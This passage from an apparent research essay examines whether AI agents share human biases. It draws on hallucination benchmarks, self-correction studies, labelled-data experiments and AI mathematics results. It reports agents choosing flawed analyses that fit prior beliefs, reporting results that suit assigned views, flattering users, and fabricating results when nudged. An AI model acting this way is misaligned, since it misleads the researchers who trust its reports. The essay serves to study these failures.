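| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 4.5 | 37.5 | 11% | 54 | 40 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 46 | 40 |

Claude Fable 5.2 comes first under the firm's scoring because it answers so many questions correctly, even though it guesses wrongly on more than half of those it can't answer. Gemini 4 Carbon overtakes it once a wrong answer loses about three times as many points as a right one gains. The best amount of doubt therefore depends on the penalty for an error. If a right answer gains one point, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50 per cent for a one-point penalty, or 80 per cent for a four-point penalty. A model told the penalty might answer differently, so the last column shows only how these particular answers would score.

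In research, how much harm an error does depends largely on whether someone will check it. A false claim about a drug's side effects could ruin years of work by people who rely on it, but a bad guess about how to prove a theorem does little harm if a proof checker rejects it a minute later. Artificial Analysis makes a similar distinction when it says that facts should never be made up but that unsuccessful attempts can be useful in programming.

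Developers can change how readily a model guesses without changing much else. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. A low rate doesn't always show good judgement, though. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates at 8 per cent, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

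The rate also varies with the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published in September, reported a rate of 15 per cent for that model. The following month the firm removed questions that had become too easy, and the same model's rate fell to 4 per cent, perhaps because ignorance is easier to recognise when the subject is very obscure. Developers' own figures may differ even more. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent and then, within hours, 2 per cent. Both figures are far enough from 51 per cent to suggest that OpenAI was measuring something else.

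### When models check their own work

Declining to answer avoids an error without correcting one. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues tested whether models could correct themselves by asking them to review their own answers, with no hint about whether the answers were right. The reviews often made the answers worse. On a sample of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 per cent after one round of review. Some earlier studies had found that self-correction worked, but the experimenters had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising.

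Self-doubt can make a researcher, human or machine, less accurate if it leads them to review every answer. Suppose the review fixes 20 per cent of wrong answers but spoils 5 per cent of right ones. A researcher who starts with 50 right answers out of 100 gains 10 and loses 2.5, ending with 57.5. One who starts with 95 gains 1 and loses 4.75, ending with 91.25. The review harms the stronger researcher because they have more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix. To break even at 95 per cent accuracy, a review has to be 19 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

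Models have since become much better at checking themselves. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model on problems whose answers a program could check, rewarding it mainly for getting them right. During training, the model began to stop partway through a solution, go back and try another approach, though nobody had shown it how. Its accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6 per cent to 71 per cent. The gain can't all be credited to better checking, because the model also learned to reason at greater length. But the result fits with what Huang and colleagues found, since the model still needed outside feedback during training before it could check its work alone.

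Ken Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) suggests that some models could correct errors but didn't start. Tsui inserted the same mistakes either into a user's question or into the model's own unfinished answer. The 14 models he tested, none of them trained to reason at length, often corrected a mistake in the user's text but missed it in their own. On average, this blind spot affected 64.5 per cent of cases. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced it by 89.3 per cent. The word was a functional equivalent of a moment's doubt, and nothing suggests that the models had to feel anything for it to work.

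Models that reason at length soon showed the opposite fault. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024), Xingyu Chen and colleagues found that one produced 13 solutions when asked to add two and three. On ordinary mathematics problems, the first solution was usually right and the later ones added little. More reasoning may even weaken useful doubt. On the Artificial Analysis test, Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4 per cent at its medium reasoning setting and 11 per cent at high. Perhaps the extra reasoning led it to give answers it would otherwise have withheld, although one model's results can't establish that.

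A researcher who checks sensibly becomes less doubtful each time a check finds nothing. Suppose a result has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, and a check catches 80 per cent of errors without raising false alarms. After one clean check, the chance of an error falls to about 8 per cent, and after a second to below 2 per cent. A third would bring it to about a third of 1 per cent, which is worth doing for a new drug but not for a seminar talk. Someone driven by a feeling of inadequacy may keep checking anyway, because the feeling was never about the result. These figures assume that the checks are independent, but a mind that has overlooked an error once is likely to overlook it again for the same reason. A different method or reader would then help more than another look.

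## Are current AI systems free of human biases?

A check is only useful if the checker would accept an unfavourable result as readily as a favourable one. Sotala and Loeb expect a machine to do so because it has no ego or career to protect. The AI agents that now analyse scientific data have neither, so researchers can test this expectation directly. Yang's experiment, which gave agents identical data under different labels, is one such test. Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, found that language models revised their theories more than human scientists did, but without regard to how wrong the theories had been.

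### Identical data under different labels

Yang tested four agents: Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model GLM-5.2. In a medical task, they had to say whether an exposure causes cancer of the pharynx, part of the throat. The exposure was COVID-19 vaccination, regular alcohol use or an unnamed "exposure X". In an election task, they had to say whether fraud had shifted the winner's margin by more than half a percentage point in the United States, Venezuela or "country X". The last task was to forecast whether an attack would succeed, by China on Taiwan, by Turkey on Cyprus or by one unnamed state on another.

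Within each task, the numbers were the same under all three labels. Yang made ten versions of each dataset and ran every agent five times on each version and label, for 1,800 runs in total. Before the runs, Yang also asked the agents which claims were more likely. All four answered that alcohol was much more likely than vaccination to cause the cancer, which agrees with the medical evidence.

The medical data described 20,000 imaginary patients, and Yang built in an exposure that multiplied the odds of cancer by about 1.8 or 1.9. To find this effect, an agent had to adjust for differences that existed before the exposure, such as earlier illnesses, because these could make one group more prone to cancer anyway. The data also recorded how often patients saw a doctor and how many medicines they took after the exposure, but adjusting for these hid some or all of the effect.

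Suppose, for example, that 600 of 1,000 exposed people have throat damage, compared with 200 of 1,000 unexposed people. Cancer develops in 3 per cent of people with damage and 1 per cent of people without it, so the exposed group has 22 cancers and the unexposed group has 14. Suppose also that everyone with damage sees a doctor often and nobody else does. An analyst who compares exposed and unexposed people among the frequent visitors finds a cancer rate of 3 per cent in both groups. Among the infrequent visitors, both rates are 1 per cent. The exposure seems harmless because the analyst has compared people who already had the same amount of damage.

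The table shows how often each agent chose an analysis with this flaw as its final answer. The last two columns come from a second version of the task, in which the exposure was harmless and the same flaw made it look harmful.

| Agent | Harmful exposure, "alcohol" | Harmful exposure, "vaccine" | Harmless exposure, "alcohol" | Harmless exposure, "vaccine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
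| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the exposure was harmful, Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the flawed analysis in 6 per cent of runs about alcohol and 66 per cent of runs about vaccines. Claude, Gemini and GLM were also 84, 70 and 88 percentage points more likely to conclude that the exposure caused cancer when it was labelled alcohol.

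### Prior belief or motivated reasoning?

An analyst can reach different conclusions from the same data without being biased. Suppose an analyst is 90 per cent sure that alcohol causes a cancer but only 1 per cent sure that vaccination does. If the data are 20 times as likely when the exposure is harmful as when it is harmless, then by Bayes's law the analyst should become more than 99 per cent sure about alcohol but only 17 per cent sure about vaccination. Gemini may have done something like this, since it often cleared the vaccine without relying on the flawed analysis.

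But a strong prior belief doesn't justify choosing a worse method. An agent might still have an honest reason to treat the two exposures differently. It might believe, for example, that vaccinated people see doctors more often for reasons unrelated to their health, so their visits need an adjustment.

The harmless version of the task tests this explanation. An agent that sincerely thought vaccine data needed the adjustment should have made it here too. If the agent was instead reasoning towards a favoured answer, it should have dropped the adjustment for vaccines, where it now suggested harm, and used it for alcohol. GLM and Gemini fit this second pattern. Claude fits it only partly, because it dropped the flawed adjustment for vaccines but never used it to blame alcohol.

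The agents also did more work after unwelcome results. In the harmful version, once Claude had run the methodologically sound analysis, it ran an average of 4.5 more commands when the label was vaccine, but only 1.1 when it was alcohol. In the harmless version, the two averages were almost equal. Borjas and Breznau suggested that human analysts stop early at a welcome result to save effort, but Claude also stopped early, even though it doesn't get tired.

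Yang calls the evidence for motivated reasoning suggestive. The verdicts in all three tasks leaned towards what the agents already believed, but this evidence was clearest in the medical task and weaker in the other two. "Motivated" describes how the agents searched for and chose analyses, and doesn't imply that they wanted anything.

GPT-5.6 Sol was the exception. It never preferred the flawed analysis under either label, and its verdicts changed noticeably with the label only in the election task. Yang read its reasoning and found that it often seemed to apply a fixed rule whether or not the results suited its prior beliefs. This suggests that developers can build agents without the bias. But GPT-5.6 Sol was still sometimes wrong despite its consistency, blaming the harmless exposure in 26 per cent of vaccine runs and 32 per cent of alcohol runs. Claude never blamed the harmless vaccine,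 perhaps because the right answer was also the one it expected.

Clearer instructions narrowed the gap between the labels. In the original harmful version, GLM blamed the exposure in every alcohol run but only 12 per cent of vaccine runs. The vaccine figure rose to 28 per cent when Yang added a sentence saying that the goal was to find the exposure's total effect, and to 46 per cent when Yang also stated that the visits and medicines came after the exposure. The gap therefore fell from 88 percentage points to 72 and then 54. Even with both additions, more than half of the vaccine runs reached the wrong verdict.

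Yang designed the data to make certain mistakes tempting, and nobody questioned the agents' choices as a colleague might. The experiment had no human participants, so it can't show whether people would have done better or worse. It does show that an analyst can be biased even without a career or reputation.

### Who revises a theory, and when?

Li and colleagues gave the same survey to 13 senior researchers, 60 doctoral students and 25 language models, counting different settings of one model separately. The survey listed 13 features of academic papers, such as the field and the estimated share of women among the authors. Participants had to choose the five features that best predicted whether a paper discussed racial inequality, say whether each made this more or less likely, and explain why. They also chose three pairs of features that they expected to work in combination. They then did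 the same for gender inequality.

The correct answers came from a machine-learning analysis of tens of thousands of papers. For single features, the score was the number of correct choices minus the number of important features given the wrong direction, all divided by five. Perfect choices scored 1, and random choices would average 0. Li and colleagues also averaged the choices of all the people and, separately, of all the models, and scored each average as if it came from one participant.

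| Task | Average person | Average model | Crowd of people | Crowd of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Gender, single features | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Race, pairs of features | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Gender, pairs of features | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

The average model did about as well as the average person on two tasks and better on the other two, by a wide margin on pairs of features for race. When predictions were averaged, the crowd of people beat the crowd of models on single features for race, and the other differences between the crowds could be due to chance. People gained more from averaging because their predictions were 86 per cent more diverse, so more of their errors cancelled out. The choice of models may explain some of this difference, since 14 of the 25 were versions of GPT or Claude.

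The models also wrote more elaborate theories. Their diagrams typically had about seven causal paths and five variables that weren't on the list, while people's had five paths and two such variables. The models' explanations were more than twice as long. Raters who didn't know who had written each theory preferred the models' theories. But Li and colleagues found no clear sign that more complex theories made better predictions, and they call the complexity partly "ornamental".

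After making their predictions, the participants saw the correct answers and could revise their explanations or keep them. The models' explanations changed 42 per cent more than the people's. This doesn't show an advantage of detachment, because how much the models changed their explanations had no detectable relationship to their earlier errors. Someone who picked four of the five features correctly should have less to change than someone who picked none. On average, the people whose predictions were worse did change their explanations more.

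This rewriting did not make the models' theories more varied either. On every task, both before and after the models saw the answers, at least 92 per cent of their explanations fell into a single dense cluster, compared with at most about 32 per cent of people's explanations.

### What a distance between texts can show

To measure revision, Li and colleagues used an OpenAI model to turn each explanation into a list of 3,072 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so a larger distance between two lists means the text changed more. The average distance was 0.145 for models and 0.102 for people.

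This measures changes in wording, which can differ from changes in belief. Replacing "more likely" with "less likely" reverses a theory but leaves almost every word in place. Conversely, a language model asked for an updated theory may write a new essay that makes the same claims in different words. Li and colleagues suspect that something like this happened, and they doubt that the models keep a stable belief to update. Asking the models to rewrite their theories without new evidence would show how much of the 42 per cent was just rewording.

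Another problem is that participants who wanted to keep their theory were instructed to say so and briefly explain why. Such a short note looks very different from the original explanation, so it could count as a large revision even if the theory hadn't changed. If most people who kept their theories had predicted well, this miscounting would have weakened the measured link between people's errors and their revisions, and the true link might be stronger than the one Li and colleagues found.

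It's harder to know whether the results apply to other research. Li and colleagues call the project a single case study, and the fixed format may suit language models. Of the 60 doctoral students, 54 had never published on racial or gender inequality. The participants' theories were only an hour or two old. Li and colleagues point out that scientists would probably find it much harder to give up theories they had worked on for years, so the experiment may understate the models' advantage.

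However, the survey presented the new evidence as the result of a careful analysis, so participants had little reason to doubt it. In a laboratory, a surprising result may come from a mistake such as using a dirty flask, and a good researcher sometimes keeps the theory and checks for errors. The survey also told participants that they had an "opportunity to refine or update" their theories, which a model trained to be helpful might treat as a request to do so.

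### Where the biases come from

A language model is first trained to predict human writing, so it learns people's mistakes along with their knowledge. For example, people choosing a budget tend to stay close to any figure they have just heard, a bias called anchoring. A model trained on their writing may do the same, even though it has no stake in the budget.

Developers then train the model to follow instructions, often using examples of good answers and people's ratings of its own answers. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, found that three human biases were stronger in models that had this further training. One was belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable.

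A later experiment found that the first stage of training matters more, although that result had seemed to show that the second was the main cause. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, took two models that had learned from different texts, trained each on the instructions that developers had used for the other, and measured 32 biases. Models that had first learned from the same text had more similar biases than models trained on the same instructions.

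The second stage still made a large difference. On one test of belief bias, where scores run from −1 to 1 and 0 means no bias, it moved one model from about 0 to 0.50 and the other from about 0 to −0.32. Both models were small by current standards, and leading systems go through much more training after the first stage, so the balance may be different for them. But if most biases come from the text, developers can't expect to remove them just by rewriting the instructions.

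Some of the models' biases aren't obviously human. In an interview with VUB, a university in Brussels, the data scientist Andres Algaba said that language models asked for a literature review tend to cite papers with shorter titles and fewer authors. An artificial researcher could therefore have biases that people wouldn't think to look for.

### Sycophancy

Training on human approval can also produce sycophancy, a tendency to change an answer to suit what the user seems to believe or want. Algaba explains that people who rate answers tend to prefer one that begins by calling their hypothesis good and suggesting improvements over one that begins by calling it poor, even when the second is more accurate. A model trained on many such ratings learns to agree with users.

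Sycophancy can look like open-mindedness because the model readily changes its answer when someone objects. One way to tell them apart is to compare the effect of pressure to agree with that of a neutral request to reconsider. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this comparison for six models. Pressure affected their answers in a clearly different way from the neutral request, so uncertainty alone doesn't explain the changes.

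A sycophantic model may protect the user's favourite theory even though it has none of its own. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) warns that agents may follow a researcher's stated expectations instead of the data. In an experiment described in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents told to take opposing points of view began with nearly identical results. Their results diverged as they explored different analyses, and they then tended to report the analyses that suited their assigned views. Two agents found almost the same negative link between immigration and support for welfare. The one assigned anti-immigration views took it as evidence that immigration reduces support, and the one assigned pro-immigration views attributed it to other differences between the countries.

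Pressure from a user can also do some good. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), researchers nudged two agents, Claude Code and Codex, to confirm published results as the agents repeated the original analyses. Claude Code's accuracy hardly changed, but Codex's rose from 62 to 74 per cent, largely because it gave up less often. In some cases, however, the agents couldn't complete the analysis. They correctly reported this without the nudge, but with it they made up plausible results, filling the gaps with numbers from the published paper.

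Users may not notice that a model is sycophantic. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. A researcher with a mistaken theory might therefore become more confident in it after a model agrees, because the model seems to have no reason to flatter anyone.

### Detachment and openness to evidence

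Being detached means having no stake in which answer is true. This is different from being open to evidence, which means changing one's mind when the evidence warrants it, and by the right amount. A coin has no stake in anything, but evidence doesn't change how it lands. A scientist may badly want a theory to be true and still give it up when an experiment contradicts it.

Detachment probably helps, because it removes one reason to resist evidence. But a mind may resist evidence for other reasons, such as a learned habit of defending its first answer. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that language models became more confident in an answer once they had chosen it, and tended to keep it despite contrary evidence. The models could also lose too much confidence when criticised. A model with both faults could give evidence too little or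 too much weight, depending on how it was presented.

A mind may also fail to use the evidence it finds. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied more than 25,000 runs by agents working on scientific problems, such as identifying the ions in a solution. In 68 per cent of the records they analysed, the agent didn't use some of the evidence it had gathered. Only 26 per cent showed an agent revising a belief because a test had refuted it. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now well behind the best, so newer models may do better. The study also had no human comparison, and people don't write down every thought either. Still, nothing suggests that these agents were protecting a theory they cared about.

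Some automated systems report results that contradict their own predictions. Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the empirical loop*, describe a system that ran psychology experiments with 288 volunteers and had to record its hypotheses before it saw any data. In one study, two of its five hypotheses received partial support and the other three received none. The researchers, some of whom work for the company that built the system, argue that it would have confirmed more of its hypotheses if it had been bending the results to fit them. This is reasonable evidence against a strong bias of that kind. But they also found that mistakes made early in a project tended to survive later checks, which they compare to anchoring.

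Developers can require an agent to record how evidence changes its beliefs. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes an agent that planned its own work, moving from hypotheses to tests and results without ever stating a belief and updating it. A different procedure made the agent give each hypothesis a probability and link every change to a particular piece of evidence. This lets a reader see when an agent has ignored a result or changed its mind for no reason, though the changes may still be too large or too small.

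Machines also have an advantage even if they are biased, because researchers can run them again. Yang could give the same agent the same data under a new label without it remembering the first attempt, which would be impossible with a human analyst. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) proposes rerunning an agent on many subsets of the data to estimate how much more likely it is to choose an analysis when the result looks favourable. A statistician can then allow for that tendency when judging the agent's original finding. Agents sometimes avoid choosing analyses this way without being told to, but the paper warns that such restraint provides no statistical guarantee.

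## Did freedom from human expectations help AI solve open mathematical problems?

In spring 2026, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, was puzzled that AI systems weren't already making big discoveries in mathematics. They knew more of the subject than any person, reasoned well, and didn't get tired or demotivated. Litt wasn't sure whether people had some "secret sauce" that made them uniquely creative (Castelvecchi, 2026, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*).

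*Nature* published those remarks on 21 May. The day before, OpenAI had announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture that most experts had believed for nearly 80 years. A natural explanation is that people rarely tried to refute the conjecture because they believed it, while the model was not held back by that belief. The model could also draw on branches of mathematics that few specialists in the problem had studied, it was cheap to run, and OpenAI had given it many other problems. Any of these might explain the success.

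### The unit distance problem

The conjecture came from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of problems. In 1946 he asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2n, because each point away from the edge has four neighbors at distance 1 and each pair contains two points.

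Erdős got more pairs of points one unit apart from the grid by choosing a longer distance as the unit. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a typical point on a large grid has 16 partners at a distance of √65, counting all directions. Shrinking the grid until that distance equals 1 gives about 8n pairs. The number 1,105 is a sum of two squares in four ways, which gives a typical point 32 partners. Larger numbers can give even more partners, but they need larger grids, so the number of partners grows very slowly.

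Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. He thought that the number of partners per point must grow more slowly than any fixed power of n, even n^0.001. Nobody had come close to proving this. The best proven limit, from 1984, allowed up to about n^(4/3) pairs, so much better arrangements had not been ruled out.

OpenAI (2026) reported that its model had found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. At that value, the number of points has to grow by a factor of about 10^71 for the number of partners to rise tenfold. With Erdős's grid, the factor needed for each tenfold rise keeps getting larger, so for large enough n the new arrangements have more pairs than the grid by any chosen margin.

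### Changing the number system

Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Each one marks a point with horizontal position a and vertical position b. Number theorists study many richer systems of this kind inside structures called number fields.

The obvious way to generalise Erdős's idea is to pick another number field and take ever larger regions of it. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, a commentary on the new proof by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, Sawin explains that this approach looks hopeless because it gives the same rate of growth as Erdős's grid whichever field one picks. A mathematician who tried it would have seen no sign that the choice of field mattered, and would have had good reason to stop.

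OpenAI's model kept the size of the region fixed and instead changed the field, using a sequence of increasingly complicated ones. Such a field can supply a regular lattice of points in a space made up of f separate planes, where f rises with the field's complexity. In each lattice, the model found many steps whose length is exactly 1 in every plane. Keeping only each point's position in one plane gives a flat arrangement in which those steps still join points one unit apart.

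Raising f multiplies both the number of points and the number of partners each point has. If each increase of f by one multiplied the points by 1,000 and the partners per point by 1.1, for example, the number of partners per point would grow roughly as n^0.014, because the logarithm of 1.1 is about 0.014 times the logarithm of 1,000. Erdős thought that growth as a fixed power of n was impossible.

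More complicated fields usually give sparser lattices, which could cancel the gain. Number theorists had known since the 1960s how to build infinite sequences of fields that limit this effect. The model applied their method to a geometry question, where few people would have thought to use it.

### What a human would have needed

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, thinks that a person could have found the construction only through an unlikely combination of circumstances. In Bloom's account, a good mathematician would have had to:

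1. spend significant time on the problem;
2. try seriously to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős often said he believed it;
3. think Erdős's construction worth generalising, and be willing to spend a long time on it;
4. know enough of the relevant number theory to see that existing results could finish the job.

If one mathematician in ten met each condition, and the conditions were independent, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. These odds are invented, but they show how a famous problem could go 80 years without the right person working on it. Noga Alon, another of the nine, believes that everyone in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem, so it did not lack attention. Expectations account for the second condition and part of the third, while the fourth depends on knowledge.

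Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had thought a little about the unit distance conjecture, but he writes that it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. He had reason to believe it, because it implies another of Erdős's conjectures, about how many different distances a set of points must contain. Mathematicians had already proved that one almost completely, so it seemed likely that someone would eventually prove the unit distance conjecture too.

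This evidence was weaker than it looked. A true consequence supports a theory only modestly if the consequence might well have been true anyway. Someone might have been 80 per cent sure of the unit distance conjecture and thought its consequence 75 per cent likely even if the conjecture was false. Learning that the consequence was true should then have made them only 84 per cent sure of the conjecture. Gowers had no stake in the answer, so this wasn't motivated reasoning. A machine that knew the same history might have reached the same belief.

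Gowers also suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the length of the hints an expert would need to find it. His first hint here is "Look for a counterexample". In a well-designed code this might take one bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds, but Gowers thinks it should count for more because it was so unexpected. By the usual formula, a fact that someone thought only 5 per cent likely carries about 4.3 bits. The expert would still need to be told to generalise the best construction, and probably to try fields of increasing complexity, so freedom from the false belief would have removed only one of several obstacles.

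Jacob Tsimerman, then at the University of Toronto, had already got past that one. He had tried to build a counterexample from number fields whose complexity stayed within a limit. He also thought of letting the complexity increase, but he calls this "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often doesn't work out. His fear seems to have been sensible, since a mathematician who followed every such idea to the end might finish a career with no results.

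Tsimerman suggests that AI systems may have an edge because they can work on difficult problems for longer without getting overwhelmed, though he adds that this was not yet reliably true. His own case supports stamina as an explanation better than freedom from expectations. He doubted the conjecture enough to try to disprove it and had the main idea, but he put it aside because of the effort it would take to pursue.

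### A mind that looked for counterexamples

OpenAI published a shortened version of the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before giving an answer. Arul Shankar, a number theorist, found that most of it dealt with constructing a counterexample. Shankar takes this as a sign of some combination of good intuition, a willingness to try long shots and "a predisposition to attempt constructions".

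A predisposition to look for counterexamples would itself be a bias. It would help a model with false conjectures but usually waste its time on true ones. This chain of thought can't show whether the model judged the problem well or just had a habit that happened to suit it, because OpenAI published it after the model had succeeded. If fifty models always tried to prove conjectures and fifty always tried to refute them, any model that disproved Erdős's conjecture would come from the second group. A better test would be to give the same model many true and false conjectures and see whether it looked for counterexamples more often when the conjecture was false.

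Some models seem to have absorbed human expectations, at least about how hard a problem is. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price began giving Erdős problems to GPT-5.2 in late 2025. They noticed that it made little progress if they told it nobody knew the answer. Barreto told Quanta Magazine that they had learned to prompt it by "gaslighting it into thinking the problem is easier than it actually is" (*Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*).

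This was an informal observation by two users, but it suggests that models put less effort into problems that their training texts describe as hopeless. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that a problem's reputation for difficulty can be self-fulfilling, because students and experts then spend less time on it. A user can at least change a model's expectations with one sentence, which rarely works with human experts.

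Human conventions about method may matter as much as beliefs about the answer. Price later used ChatGPT to solve Erdős problem 1196, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as 2, 5, 9 and 21. According to Castelvecchi, people who had worked on the problem began by restating it in terms of probability. The model worked with it as Erdős had stated it. Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, compared the result to a chess opening that nobody had considered because of "human aesthetics and convention". The model seems to have benefited from not following this human habit, although it might have followed a different one.

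### Knowledge, cheap time and luck

The unit distance proof joined two distant subjects, which suggests that breadth of knowledge mattered a great deal. Melanie Matchett Wood, a number theorist at Harvard, makes the strongest case for this. She believes that the experts who studied the model's proof would have found a counterexample in about the same amount of time if someone had assembled them a month earlier to look for one. But nobody had a particular reason to assemble them or persuade them to look. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) makes a similar judgement.

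Nobody can test Wood's claim now that the experts know the answer, and Tsimerman warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious. Still, mathematicians were able to use the idea. Within weeks, they had improved the result, and four of them, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another of Erdős's conjectures. If Wood is right, human mathematicians had the necessary ability between them but no reason to apply it here. Their belief in the conjecture was part of the problem, and so was specialisation. Litt suggests that the incentives that divide mathematics into separate fields may have prevented some good work.

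A machine that works quickly can seem more open-minded than a human researcher. Suppose a mathematician gives a conjecture a 5 per cent chance of being false, and thinks that if it is false, a year's work has a one in five chance of finding a counterexample. That year has a 1 per cent chance of success, so most people would sensibly do something else. A machine might give the same estimates but need only three hours for each attempt. It could try a hundred such conjectures in under two weeks and would refute one on average. Anyone who saw only the success might think the machine had ignored expert opinion, when it had tried the conjecture because each attempt took so little time.

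But stamina and detachment can't be the whole explanation, because earlier models had both. In 2016, the computer scientist Henry Yuen proved a theorem about how quickly the chance of winning falls when players have to win many copies of a quantum game at once. He left a stronger version open and always meant to return to it. In summer 2026 he gave the problem to GPT-5.5, which made little progress. Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* describes how OpenAI solved it about a month later with a more capable model. Nothing suggests that GPT-5.5 had been bored or discouraged, so the newer model was presumably just better at mathematics.

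This largely answers Litt's puzzle. Persistent systems failed to make big discoveries while they lacked skill, and began to make them as their skill improved. Persistence may multiply the value of skill, but a persistent system that can't recognise a promising idea will only produce more bad attempts.

Luck across many attempts is harder to assess. Wood points out that the unit distance proof doesn't show how often AI has wrongly claimed to have a proof. OpenAI had tested the model on a collection of Erdős problems, but its announcement didn't give the number of failures. Other figures from that period suggest failure was normal. Quanta Magazine reports that Google DeepMind's best agent solved 9 of the 353 open Erdős problems it tried in May, or about 2.5 per cent. In August, OpenAI announced ten more results, and researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems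 without success. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* complained that the company hadn't said how many.

A low success rate limits what a correct proof can show about the mind that produced it. If one attempt in 40 succeeds, that success may be partly due to chance, such as an early decision to look at number fields.

### The October release

OpenAI gave a much better idea of the failure rate on 6 October 2026, when it posted 722 manuscripts covering 372 problems. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reported that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so roughly 9 per cent of the attempts produced a result worth publishing. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer note in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI counted 63 per cent of the 372 problems as fully solved, which puts complete solutions at about 6 per cent of attempts.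 OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch (October 2026), and Leech and colleagues counted 14 others that needed repairs.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each published result took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If failed attempts took as long, OpenAI used about 32 hours of thinking for every problem on which it made progress. A person with the same success rate who could make only one attempt a year would need more than a decade for each success, so they would have to choose problems much more carefully.

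Human mathematicians choose what to work on partly by judging whether a statement is probably true and whether a method is likely to work. A system that can attempt 4,000 problems has less need for these judgments. Litt had already written in May that people choose a few questions out of curiosity, while the best autonomous AI mathematics had come from "trawling through entire problem lists".

If AI succeeded mainly by doubting what people believe, most of the October results should be counterexamples to popular conjectures. Leech and colleagues found that only 78 of the 372, or 21 per cent, were counterexamples, so false conjectures alone can't explain most of the results. This is a rough test, because a counterexample can confirm what experts already suspected and a general proof can surprise them. OpenAI also published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results,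 so outsiders can't see how often the model worked against a common belief.

### Expected and unexpected answers

The most famous results of 2026 went both ways:

| Result | Earlier expectation | What the proof showed |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture (May) | True | False |
| Jacobian conjecture (July) | Many had tried to prove it | False |
| Unitary synthesis (October) | Impossible | Possible |
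| Exponential Time Hypothesis (October) | True | False |
| Unique Games Conjecture (October) | Experts disagreed | True |
| L = BPL (October) | True | True |
| VP ≠ VNP (November) | True | True |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | True | True |

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the clearest later case of a false consensus. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing yes or no for each of n variables to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps, so each extra variable doubles the work. The hypothesis was, roughly, that even with the best method, the work would double each time some fixed number of variables was added. Computer scientists relied on it to show that many other problems were hard.

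In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a method that refuted the exponential time hypothesis. With these methods, the larger the problem, the more variables must be added to double the work. Anthropic wrote in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days. Perhaps they could have found such a proof earlier if they had believed one existed. But simplifying a proof is much easier than discovering it, so their speed doesn't show that disbelief was the main obstacle.

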